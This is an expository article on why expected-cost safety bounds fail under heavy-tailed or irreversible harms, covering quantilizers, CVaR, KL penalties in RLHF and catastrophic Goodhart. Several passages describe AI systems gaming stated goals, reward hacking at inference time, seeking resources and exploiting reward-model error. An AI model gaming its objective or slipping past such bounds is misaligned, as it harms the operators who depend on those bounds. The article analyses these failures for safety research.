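# When expected-cost safety bounds fail under heavy-tailed or irreversible harms

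## What a bound on expected cost does and does not promise

An *expected-cost bound* is a guarantee that the probability-weighted average of the harm a system does stays below a stated budget. Several methods for making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safer rely on such guarantees, and although their mathematics differs, they all control an average. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring part of a trusted range of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Other methods penalise a system for departing from trusted behaviour or for side effects on its surroundings, or train it under a limit on average cost.

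The average harm is a good summary when mishaps are common and small. But it can be low even when a rare outcome would be ruinous, and for some kinds of harm it has no finite value.

### Costs, policies and budgets

A *cost* is a nonnegative number that measures the harm of a single action or of a whole episode (one run of the system from start to finish). If a delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 each time it bumps into someone, an episode with four bumps has a cost of 4.

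A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The rule may be random, such as "turn left here with probability 0.9". *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the most general form of policy, which takes everything the system has observed so far and returns a probability for each available action. The policy and the chance events of the world together determine the probability of every possible course of events, so the cost of an episode is a random quantity, C. Its *expectation*, E[C], is the sum of each possible cost times its probability. A robot that costs 0 in three episodes out of four and 8 in the fourth has an expected cost of 2, although no single episode costs 2.

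The bound E[C] ≤ d limits the expected cost to a *budget*, d. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses a budget of 25 for simulated robots whose episodes last up to 1,000 steps. In its locomotion tasks, a step costs 1 if the robot exceeds its speed limit and 0 otherwise. A robot meets this budget if it speeds for 25 steps in every episode, or if it speeds for all 1,000 steps in one episode out of forty and never in the others.

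### Three policies with the same average

Three invented policies make the difference easier to see. Each has a mean cost of exactly 10.

| Policy | Cost of an episode | Chance of any cost | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 100 one time in ten, otherwise 0 | 1/10 | 10 |
| C | 10 million one time in a million, otherwise 0 | 1/1,000,000 | 10 |

All three pass a budget of 10 and fail a budget of 9. Tetteh and Fleming also use B to illustrate their budget of 25. Its mean is comfortably within that budget, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) give a general version in *BCPPO*. A policy that costs nothing in 95% of episodes and L in the rest passes whenever 0.05L is within budget, so a budget of 10 allows an L of 200. As the bad episodes become rarer, L can grow in proportion, without limit.

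### Markov's inequality

A bound on the mean does still rule something out, and Markov's inequality gives the exact amount. Write m for the mean cost and pick any level x above zero. Sort the possible outcomes into those that cost less than x and those that cost x or more. The cheaper outcomes add at least zero to the mean, because costs are never negative. The dearer outcomes each cost at least x, so together they add at least x times their total probability. Hence m ≥ x · P(C ≥ x), and dividing by x gives

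P(C ≥ x) ≤ m / x.

With a mean of 10, the chance of a cost of 100 or more is at most one in ten, and the chance of a cost of 10 million or more is at most one in a million. Policy B reaches the first limit exactly, and policy C reaches the second. For every x above 10, some policy with the same mean costs x with probability 10/x and nothing otherwise. We therefore cannot improve the inequality without knowing more about the policy than its mean, and the bound puts no ceiling on how bad an episode can be. The bound is also weak near the budget, since it allows the chance of a cost of 11 or more to be as high as 91%.

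The derivation also assumes that costs are never negative. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) allows negative costs so that a vehicle can refuel on its way. That makes sense for fuel, but if costs measure harm, negative costs from good episodes could offset a disaster in the average, and the inequality would no longer hold.

A designer can also use the inequality to set the budget. Keeping the mean cost below 0.01 is enough to keep the chance of a 10-million loss below one in a billion, but a budget that strict also forbids policy A, whose worst episode costs 10. It is better to change what the cost counts. If an episode costs 1 when a catastrophe happens and 0 when it does not, the mean cost equals the probability of catastrophe, so the budget limits that probability directly. Counting unsafe steps also works, but gives a looser bound. *A Survey of Constraint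 Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in one. For example, a robot that spends 50 steps in a danger zone in 1% of its episodes, and none in the rest, has an expected count of 0.5 but only a 0.01 probability of entering the zone. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that, with a suitable cost, a limit on the mean implies a limit on the probability of harm, but the two limits are not equivalent.

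### Four ways an average can mislead

Markov's inequality assumes that the mean is finite and known. In practice, an average can mislead in four separate ways, and fixing one can leave the others unfixed.

A bound on expected cost can hide rare large losses. Policy C does no harm in 999,999 episodes out of a million and loses 10 million in the remaining one, so its expected cost is 10, the same as that of a policy that loses 10 every time. An insurer with many independent contracts and large reserves can reasonably treat the two policies as equivalent, but an organisation that a single loss of 10 million would bankrupt has no such reason to be indifferent.

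The average can also be infinite, or finite but too hard to estimate with any realistic test. This happens with *heavy-tailed* costs, where the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, where the chance of a cost above x is (θ/x)^a for every x above a minimum θ. The exponent a is the *tail index*, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. With θ = 1 and a = 2, the mean is 2 and one episode in 10,000 costs more than 100. Under an exponential distribution with the same mean, the chance of exceeding 100 is about 2 in 10²².

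If the index falls to 1, the chance of exceeding x halves whenever x doubles. Costs between 1 and 2 have probability 1/2, costs between 2 and 4 have probability 1/4, costs between 4 and 8 have probability 1/8, and so on. Each band adds at least 1/2 to the mean, because its probability times its lower end is 1/2. There are infinitely many bands, so the mean is infinite, as it is for every index below 1. A policy with such costs cannot meet any finite budget on expected cost. Test results alone will not reveal this, because the average of any finite sample is finite, although it does not converge to a finite value as the sample grows.

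Indices this low have been estimated from real data. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from both nuclear accidents and cyber incidents, and below 1 for pandemic casualties. Some of the evidence is weaker. In a study of banks' operational losses, six of eight business lines had an estimated index below 1, but only two were below it at the 95% confidence level. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) puts the index near 0.7 for nuclear accident losses above $30 million, whereas safety analysis had predicted heavy-tailed damage with a finite mean and variance. None of these estimates concerns AI systems directly.

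Chen and Wang accept that real losses cannot be infinite, since there is only so much money in the world. They still defend infinite-mean models, because these often fit the data better and because imposing a cap can give varying or misleading answers. For example, for a Pareto cost with θ = 1 and an index of 0.7, a cap of one million makes the mean about 208, while a cap of one billion makes it about 1,668. Both means are finite, but they depend mostly on a guess about the cap.

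Even without a heavy tail, testing may never reveal the mean cost. A thousand trial episodes of policy C have a 99.9% chance of showing zero total cost, and a 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once requires about three million episodes.

Optimisation also matters, because training searches for high reward and can use whatever freedom the constraint leaves. A common training method subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to E[C] − d. Tetteh and Fleming note that under this method two policies with the same mean cost produce the same violation, however differently their costs are spread across episodes. Policies A and C therefore receive the same penalty, and if C earns slightly more reward, training favours it, which moves probability into the tail though no one intended it.

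*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which the best policy under a limit c on expected total damage chooses the damaging action with probability c/(1+c). Expected damage then equals the limit, but the damage per episode varies widely. Suppose that each use of the action earns a reward and does one unit of damage, and that the alternative ends the episode. With c = 5, the policy picks the damaging action five times out of six. About 17% of episodes then see no damage, and about 2.6% see 20 units or more, four times the limit. McMahan and Zhu prove more generally that policies that are optimal under an expected-cost limit can exceed it by arbitrarily large amounts in individual runs. These results show what can happen, but a mean constraint also helps with the tail when the easiest way to lower the mean is to remove the worst episodes. Hou and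 colleagues acknowledge that it can help indirectly.

Finally, some harm is *irreversible*, meaning that the earlier options cannot be restored afterwards. Moving a file to the wrong folder is reversible, but deleting the only copy is not. An average over time assumes that operation continues. If policy B runs once a day and its loss of 100 is a repair bill, a year of operation will cost close to 10 a day. If the loss is the permanent closure of the plant, there are no later days without losses to balance it. Conventional reinforcement learning algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that a suitable policy can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in many applications, because an agent often cannot recover by itself after a catastrophic action.

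### VaR and CVaR

Two measures from finance describe the tail directly. Both depend on α, the fraction of outcomes counted as the tail, so α = 0.1 means the worst tenth. *Value at risk*, or VaR, is the smallest cost level that episodes exceed with probability at most α. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses this form. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, also called expected shortfall, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

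Suppose ten equally likely episodes cost 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and α is 0.2. The VaR is 8, because episodes exceed 8 with probability exactly 0.2. The CVaR is 9.5, the average cost of the worst fifth (the episodes that cost 9 and 10). If the most expensive episode cost 1,000 instead of 10, the VaR would still be 8, but the CVaR would rise to 504.5. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, object to VaR because it marks where the worst cases begin but does not measure how serious they are.

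Their definition of expected shortfall also covers cases where the α tail includes only part of an outcome's probability. With the original ten costs and α = 0.15, the tail includes all the probability of the episode that costs 10 and half the probability of the episode that costs 9, so the CVaR is about 9.67.

Keeping VaR at or below ℓ is the same as keeping the probability of a cost above ℓ at or below α. CVaR is never smaller than VaR or the mean, so keeping CVaR under a limit keeps both of them under it too. Notation varies between papers. Hou and colleagues, for example, use α for the confidence level, so their 0.95 corresponds to a tail fraction of 0.05.

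### Why designers use expectations anyway

Expectations are attractive mainly because they are linear. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the parts depend on one another. The expected cost of an episode is therefore the sum of its steps' expected costs, and if two subsystems each have an expected cost of at most 5, their combined expected cost is at most 10.

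Linearity also makes optimisation easier. Grand-Clément shows how a policy's expected return splits by starting state, which lets an algorithm evaluate a long plan one step at a time. Expected cost has the same structure as expected reward. Wachi and colleagues give this as one reason expected-cost constraints are popular, since a designer can subtract a weighted cost from the reward, run an ordinary learning algorithm, and adjust the weight until the expected cost is within the limit.

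Stricter requirements tend to lose these advantages. McMahan and Zhu study the requirement that the running total of costs be certain never to exceed the budget. They prove that finding the best policy is then NP-hard even with a single state and two actions, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. They also find efficient algorithms for cases where the costs need only a few digits of precision. CVaR, unlike the expectation, is not time-consistent, so the plan with the best CVaR today may no longer have the best CVaR tomorrow, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

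The checks start with the four kinds of bound: quantilizers, penalties on distance from a trusted policy, budgets on mean cost, and penalties on side effects. They then cover repeated decisions, irreversible harm, how to choose a tail measure, and whether to change the measure or the cost function itself. The last checks cover training under a tail constraint and estimating the tail from limited data.

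## Checking a quantilizer's bound when the harm is rare and large

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is meant for systems whose stated goal leaves out something their operators care about. A maximiser takes the action that scores highest on the stated goal, and that action may score so high because of the omission. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash.

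A quantilizer starts from a *reference distribution*, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks those actions by the stated goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1, it imitates the reference distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions with nonzero probability under the reference distribution.

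### Where the 1/q bound comes from

An action a has probability p(a) under the reference distribution and Q(a) under the quantilizer. The quantilizer ranks actions from best score to worst and adds up their reference probabilities until the total reaches q. Each action inside this top slice gets Q(a) = p(a)/q. If an action lies across the edge of the slice, only the part of its reference probability inside the slice is divided by q. Actions entirely below the edge get zero.

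Suppose four actions, best first, have reference probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60, and q is 0.1. The slice contains all of the first action and half of the second, so the quantilizer picks each of them with probability 0.5. The first action has become 10 times likelier and the second 5 times likelier. The *density ratio*, Q(a)/p(a), can never exceed 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action a.

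Now let c(a) be the cost of an action, averaged over whatever may follow from it. Because c(a) is never negative, we can multiply both sides by it and add up over all actions:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a) = E_p[c]/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the reference distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The derivation assumes only that c is non-negative, so the bound holds for every such cost function at once, including harms the designer never thought of, which is the method's main attraction.

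### Why no other policy gains more

Taylor also proved a converse, that any policy P satisfying the same guarantee for every non-negative cost function must obey the quantilizer's cap on every action. Suppose an action a has positive reference probability p(a) and a cost of 1/p(a), and every other action has a cost of zero. The expected cost is then 1 under the reference distribution and P(a)/p(a) under P, so the guarantee requires P(a)/p(a) to be at most 1/q. An action with zero reference probability must also have zero probability under P, since otherwise its cost could be as large as we like without affecting the reference average.

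The policy that scores best on the stated goal under this cap gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. If a policy used a worse action while a better one was still below its cap, moving some probability from the worse to the better would raise its score. This optimal policy is the quantilizer. A limit on KL divergence constrains an average of log density ratios and does not impose this cap on each action.

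### The exact worst case is a CVaR

The factor 1/q is an upper limit, and for many cost functions the quantilizer cannot reach it. The exact worst case occurs when the stated goal ranks actions by how harmful they are. The quantilizer then picks from the most harmful fraction q of the reference distribution, so its expected cost is the average cost over that fraction, which is the reference distribution's CVaR with tail fraction q.

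The same identity appears in finance and control theory as the dual form of CVaR. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) uses a version in which an adversary may reweight the outcomes, making each one up to 1/α times as likely, as long as the probabilities still add to 1. The highest expected cost the adversary can achieve is the CVaR with tail fraction α. This equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the maximum cost as α approaches 0. *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR* (Light, 2026) obtains a CVaR in the same way when comparing uncertain business outcomes under limits on how much weight each comparison can receive. With finitely many comparisons, sorting them is enough to find the worst weighting.

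The worst case reaches the bound of 1/q times the reference mean exactly when a fraction q or less of the actions accounts for all the cost, as with a rare catastrophe. This is because q times the CVaR is the part of the reference mean that comes from the worst fraction q of actions, and that part equals the whole mean only if all the other actions have zero cost.

If one action in 10,000 in a reference distribution causes a loss of 1,000,000 and the rest are harmless, the mean cost is 100. A 0.01-quantilizer can raise the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 100, which makes the expected cost 10,000. If every action cost 100 instead, the mean and Taylor's bound of 10,000 would stay the same, but every quantilizer would have an expected cost of exactly 100.

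Heavy-tailed costs lie between these extremes. If costs follow a Pareto distribution with minimum θ and tail index a, the worst fraction q begins at a cost of θq^(−1/a). Costs above that level are also Pareto, with the same index and a minimum q^(−1/a) times larger. When a is above 1, the mean of a Pareto distribution is proportional to its minimum, so the worst case is the reference mean times q^(−1/a). With a = 2 and q = 0.01, this factor is 10, while 1/q is 100. As a falls towards 1, the factor approaches 1/q.

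The table gives the exact worst case for a 0.01-quantilizer when the reference mean is 100. Taylor's bound is 10,000 in every row.

| Cost of an action under the reference distribution | Worst expected cost |
|---|---|
| always 100 | 100 |
| exponential | about 561 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 1,000 |
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | about 6,580 |
| 1,000,000 one time in 10,000, otherwise 0 | 10,000 |

These figures assume that the cost depends on which action the system picks. If every action carried the same 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, no ranking of the actions could raise that chance. Checking the bound therefore requires the spread of c(a) across actions, because the spread of final outcomes can overstate the worst case.

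### How likely is a harmful ranking?

A quantilizer reaches its worst-case expected cost only if harmful actions score near the top on its goal. If the score is unrelated to the harm, the expected cost stays at the reference mean, and if harmful actions tend to score badly, it falls below that mean.

A goal can be nearly right and still rank the worst action first. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. Sending both trains straight on is best, turning one wastes time, and turning both causes a crash. The agent's values match the humans' in three of the four cases, but it gives the crash the highest value. A strong enough maximiser will cause the crash every time. If human operators cause it once in 10,000 decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer based on their behaviour will cause it once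 in 100, which is far less often than the maximiser but 100 times as often as the operators.

Cross and colleagues also prove that, in a continuous, bounded world, such catastrophic goals exist no matter how closely the agent's values must match human values, unless the match must be perfect. Their construction adds a thin spike of value at the worst state. They note that this is not a natural goal and that their theorem does not establish how often training would produce such a goal. They suggest quantilizers as one possible way forward because the damage depends on strong optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reports a related result for a proxy goal that conveys limited information about what people want. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises this proxy causes catastrophe, but a sufficiently constrained agent can improve on the status quo.

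### Checking the reference distribution

The bound is relative to the reference distribution, so if that distribution is dangerous, the quantilizer can be too. If the actions that cause catastrophe have a total reference probability of r, the quantilizer's chance of causing one is at most r/q. With r = 0.005 and q = 0.01, this limit is one half. If r is at least q, the quantilizer may cause a catastrophe every time it acts. To guarantee a chance of at most δ, q must be at least r/δ. A designer who wants to use q = 0.01 and will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe needs a reference distribution with a chance of at most 1 in a million.

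MIRI's argument that quantilizers avoid extreme strategies depends on the same condition. A quantilizer is unlikely to seize resources, or to hand its task to a maximiser, if such actions are rare under the reference distribution. They may be rare if the distribution is based on human behaviour, but may not be if it is uniform over everything the system could do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses decision rules for a tendency to seek power, including quantilizers with a uniform reference distribution.

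If the mean cost under the reference distribution is infinite, Taylor's inequality gives no useful bound on the quantilizer's expected cost. The cap on density ratios still limits the chance of exceeding any given cost. For example, suppose the cost has a Pareto distribution with θ = 1 and an index of 0.7, which is in the range that Chen and Wang collected for nuclear accidents and cyber losses. The chance of a cost above one million is then about 1 in 16,000 under the reference distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer can multiply that chance by at most 100, to about 1 in 160.

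A quantilizer's safety also limits its performance. If only one human plan in a million would succeed at a difficult task, a quantilizer needs a q of around one in a million to succeed reliably, and its expected cost may then be a million times the reference level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects quantilizers, predicting that their uniform restrictions on planning and execution would significantly reduce performance and would not be cost-effective.

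### Quantilizing many times

A bound for one decision does not carry over unchanged to a series of decisions. Taylor's example has two independent games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and wins that amount, and the reference distribution is uniform. Let q be 1/8.

A quantilizer that treats the games separately picks each number from the range 0.875 to 1, so the pair lies in a square that covers 1/64 of all possible pairs. A quantilizer that treats the two games as a single decision picks from the top eighth of pairs, those that add up to 1.5 or more. If all the harm comes from pairs in the small square, separate quantilizing has 64 times the reference cost and joint quantilizing has 8 times.

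Separate quantilizing has a higher average total, 1.875 against about 1.667. But a joint quantilizer that is also allowed to multiply the cost by 64 averages about 1.882, slightly more than the separate version. This agrees with the optimality theorem, because the separate version is not a quantilizer over pairs.

The limits on density ratios multiply across decisions, so n decisions can raise the expected cost by a factor of up to (1/q)^n. Chow and colleagues prove a sequential form of the CVaR identity in which the adversary must divide a single multiplicative budget among all the steps. If a designer divides the budget evenly to keep an episode of 100 decisions within a factor of 10, each action can become only about 2.3% likelier, and each step discards only about the worst-scoring 2.3% of the reference distribution.

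If costs add up across decisions, each decision contributes at most 1/q times its own reference cost, so the total is at most 1/q times the reference total. Taylor constructed a case to show why it is dangerous to assume that costs add up this way. A trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer writes a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the system's trades spell out the code of a hostile AI, each choice is still at most twice as likely as under the reference distribution, so adding up costs gives an expected harm of at most twice the reference level. But all the harm comes from the full sequence, which is 2^1,000,000 times more likely than under the reference distribution. A system that produced this sequence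 would therefore pass an analysis that assumes additive costs, although Taylor did not claim that quantilizing each choice separately would produce it.

Vanessa Kosoy's 2018 extension, listed in LessWrong's *Quantilization*, covers sequential problems in which a hidden penalty depends on the state of the world. The density ratio compares how often the new policy and the reference policy visit each state, with later visits counting for less. Kosoy proved that the best policy can be found in polynomial time. For the trading system, the protection would depend on what counts as a state. If the state includes the file's contents, the policy cannot favour the hostile program without a huge density ratio, but if it includes only the share price, the calculation leaves out the harm.

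### Comparing quantilizers with imitation and maximisation

Non-negative cost is a strong assumption if unseen effects can also be good. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) drops this assumption. The true reward is U + I, where U is the stated goal and I is an unknown "implicit" reward. The reference distribution D consists of human demonstrations, about which Carey assumes only that their average implicit reward is at least −k. Which policy has the best guaranteed performance then depends on the possible range of I.

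If I can be arbitrarily bad but never better than some cap c, a quantilizer guarantees at least

E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q,

and, with a suitable q, it has the best guarantee of any policy. With c = 0 this reduces to Taylor's result. The last term is there because hidden benefits can mask hidden losses in the average. Suppose 99% of the demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other 1% have a hidden loss of 990. The average is zero, so k = 0 and the demonstrations look harmless, but a 0.01-quantilizer that happens to pick the bad 1% loses 990. Taylor had raised a similar worry about ordinary actions whose distant consequences are very good or very bad. A quantilizer may keep the costs of such actions and lose the benefits that balanced them.

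Carey finds that if the hidden term I can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −c, quantilizing cannot give a better guarantee than the better of maximisation and imitation. Maximisation guarantees the highest available U minus c, and imitation guarantees the demonstrators' average U minus k. If I has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. A quantilizer is therefore best suited to cases where the hidden harm may be enormous and the hidden benefit is small.

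A smaller q is not always better. Suppose the score on the stated goal is uniform between 0 and 1,000 under the reference distribution, the average hidden loss is 5, and there are no hidden benefits. A q-quantilizer then guarantees at least 1,000 − 500q − 5/q on average. This guarantee is highest at q = 0.1, where it is 900. It is 495 for pure imitation (q = 1) and also 495 at q = 0.01, where the average hidden loss could reach 500. This calculation considers only average harm. If the hidden loss of 5 comes from a 1 in a million chance of losing 5 million, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise that chance to 1 in 100,000.

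### Carey's experiments and later tests

Carey tried the method in three simulated environments, each with a stated goal that differed from true performance:

- In Mountain Car, the true aim is to reach the finish quickly, but the stated goal rewards being far to the right. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. The demonstrations were 901 manually played episodes.
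- In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay up and move forward, but the stated goal rewards leaning forward. The maximiser leaned until it fell. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
- In Video Pinball, the designer wants a high score without the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the stated goal counts only the score. The maximiser trapped the ball. Carey used 380 recorded games.

Quantilizers with q between 0.01 and 0.5 had better true performance than the maximiser in all three environments. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers with larger q did only slightly better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. In theory, Video Pinball should have been the best case for quantilizers, since it was the only environment where the implicit reward had an upper limit.

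Carey gives two reasons why practice may depart from theory. The quantilizers learned from only a sample of demonstrations, and each was a neural network trained to copy the best of them, so it only approximated the distribution in the theorem. An approximation can give some probability to actions that the demonstrators would never take, and then the guarantee no longer applies. The experiments are also weak evidence about rare harm. Each maximiser failed in a way that was easy to see, and a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations would probably contain no example of a one-in-a-million disaster.

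The closest tests since 2025 are of best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a scoring model picks the highest-scoring one. The cost of the chosen answer cannot exceed the combined cost of all n, so its expected cost is at most n times that of a single answer. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a 0.01-quantilizer. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic and always gets the top score, best-of-100 picks a catastrophic one about 1% of the time.

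*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true quality inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, a pattern also seen in practice, for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n. Its proposed remedy, HedgeTune, looks for the selection strength that avoids the decline, and it reduced the problem in experiments. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces the weakness of best-of-n to scoring models that are accurate only on typical answers, and proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual answers. This evidence supports moderate selection, but it concerns the overall quality of the chosen answers, which can improve while the chance of a rare disaster rises.

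Sampling is practical when q is moderate. When q is one in a million, it takes about a million draws to find one action in the top millionth, so the system would have to search for good actions directly. It is unclear how to do that while keeping the cap on density ratios. In a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one of the writers said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

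### Cutting off the top, or covering fewer costs

Some readers of Taylor's work have asked why a quantilizer should keep the highest-scoring actions, since those are the most likely to exploit a flaw in the goal. It could instead pick from between the 90th and 99th percentiles. This removes the danger if every catastrophic action scores above the 99th percentile, but slightly increases it if the catastrophic actions score at the 95th. The remaining slice contains 9% of the reference distribution, so the density ratio rises from 10 to about 11.1, and a catastrophe with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 can reach 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 1,000.

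The cut therefore relies on an assumption about where the harm lies, which Taylor's guarantee does not need. The assumption can be reasonable if the designer knows that the goal becomes less reliable towards the top. A designer who knew the full distribution of the errors could even calculate the best percentile and always take the action there. However, small mistakes about the tail of that distribution can greatly change the calculated percentile, and always taking a single action removes the protection of the 1/q cap.

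Another proposal is to protect against only the cost functions that a model can learn and compute efficiently. Protecting against all of them is a severe requirement and offers no obvious way to train a system. Developers would instead train two models together, one to search for a cost function that makes the policy look bad and the other to adjust the policy in response. This would give a practical algorithm close to existing methods for learning from demonstrations, and it might allow more useful behaviour. But the guarantee would cover only harms that the first model can represent and find, and the demonstrations it learns from may not include a rare catastrophe.

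## Checking a penalty on distance from a reference policy

A quantilizer caps how much more likely any single action can become. Developers of language models more often penalise the average distance between the new model and a trusted one. This looser limit bounds expected cost when the cost has a light tail, but not when it has a heavy tail.

### How developers use the penalty

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones people compared, so training hard for high scores can push the language model towards unusual answers that score well but are bad.

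To discourage this, developers subtract a penalty from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective as

maximise E_Q[r] − β · KL(Q ‖ p).

Here r is the reward model's score, Q is the new policy, and p is the reference policy, often the language model as it was before this stage of training. The strength of the penalty is set by β. KL(Q ‖ p) is the average of log(Q/p) over the new policy's answers, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the new policy makes an answer ten times more likely, that answer contributes log 10, about 2.3 nats, multiplied by how often the new policy gives it. Most RLHF systems still used a KL penalty in 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

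The penalty is meant to keep the model close to the reference policy, where the reward model is accurate. By similar reasoning, if the reference policy has a low expected cost from harm, a new policy close to it should too. That inference needs an assumption about the tail of the cost distribution.

### Three limits on distance and the tails they need

The expected cost under the new policy equals the average under the reference policy of the cost times the density ratio, E_p[(Q/p)·c]. Each way of limiting the density ratio gives a different bound on this average.

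| Limit on the new policy | Bound on its expected cost | What the cost needs under the reference policy | Pareto costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| density ratio at most K | K · E_p[c] | finite mean | index above 1 |
| chi-squared divergence at most D | E_p[c] + √(D · Var_p[c]) | finite variance | index above 2 |
| KL divergence at most D | (D + log E_p[e^(λc)]) / λ, for any λ > 0 | finite exponential moment for some λ > 0 | none |

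The first row is the quantilizer's bound, with K = 1/q. The chi-squared divergence in the second row is the average of (Q/p − 1)² under the reference policy, and the bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If costs have a standard deviation of 50 under the reference policy and the chi-squared divergence is at most 4, the expected cost can rise by at most 100.

The third row is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which depends on an exponential moment, the average of e^(λc). A heavy tail falls too slowly for this average to be finite at any positive λ, so the bound is infinite. For example, a lognormal cost has finite variance but no finite exponential moment, so a chi-squared limit bounds its mean but a KL limit does not.

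Any cost with a maximum has finite exponential moments, but a KL limit can still constrain its expected value only weakly. Policy C, for example, loses 10 million one time in a million and has an expected cost of 10. With C as the reference policy, a KL limit of 0.5 nats allows the chance of that loss to rise to about 5.1% and the expected cost to about 507,000. A chi-squared limit of 0.5 allows a chance of about 1 in 1,400 and an expected cost of about 7,100.

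### How little KL a heavy tail requires

Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of a cost above x is 1/x² for every x above 1. The mean cost is 2, and the chance of a cost above one million is 1 in 10¹². A new policy multiplies the probability of every outcome above one million by 10⁷, which raises that chance to 1 in 100,000, and makes all other outcomes very slightly less likely. The more likely outcomes add 0.00001 × log(10⁷), or about 0.00016 nats, to the KL divergence from the reference policy, and the other outcomes subtract about 0.00001. The total divergence is about 0.00015 nats.

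The change adds at least 10 to the mean, because each extra outcome costs over one million. The actual increase is about 20, because costs above one million average two million. The next table repeats the calculation for other tails, raising the chance of a cost above one million to 1 in 100,000 each time.

| Cost under the reference policy | Original chance | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Added to the mean |
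|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 1 in 10⁹ | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.00015 | 100 | 20 |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.00029 | 10⁸ | 15 |
| exponential, mean 2 | e^(−500,000) | 5.0 | about e^(499,977) | 10 |

The exponential cost requires over 30,000 times as much KL as the Pareto cost with index 2 to produce half the increase in the mean. The chi-squared divergence would reveal the change for an index of 3 but is very small for an index of 1.5, where the variance is infinite. If the threshold moves to one billion and the new chance to 1 in 100 million, the increases in the mean stay the same, but the KL for an index of 2 falls to about 0.0000002 and the chi-squared divergence for an index of 1.5 falls to about 0.003.

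### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this happens for every heavy tail. In the paper, the reward model's score is U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an answer and X is the error.

By their Theorem 1, given any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε, for any target M and any ε > 0. The proof generalises the calculation above. For a level t, we scale up the probability of values above t to a total of c/t and scale down the rest. The mean rises by about c or more, because the added probability is on values above t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases, for any c, whereas with an exponential tail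 the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the KL divergence does not vanish.

Theorem 2 covers light-tailed distributions. For these, a bounded KL divergence keeps the mean bounded, and the change in the mean goes to zero as the KL divergence does.

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. A language model writes by adding one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. We can therefore reweight whole texts by their reward and then work out which next-token probabilities would produce the reweighted distribution. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an expected reward above M and a KL divergence below ε.

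A corollary of these results is that if V is light-tailed but the error makes U heavy-tailed, the expected reward can go to infinity as the KL goes to zero, while the expected utility ends up no higher than the reference policy's. The paper calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

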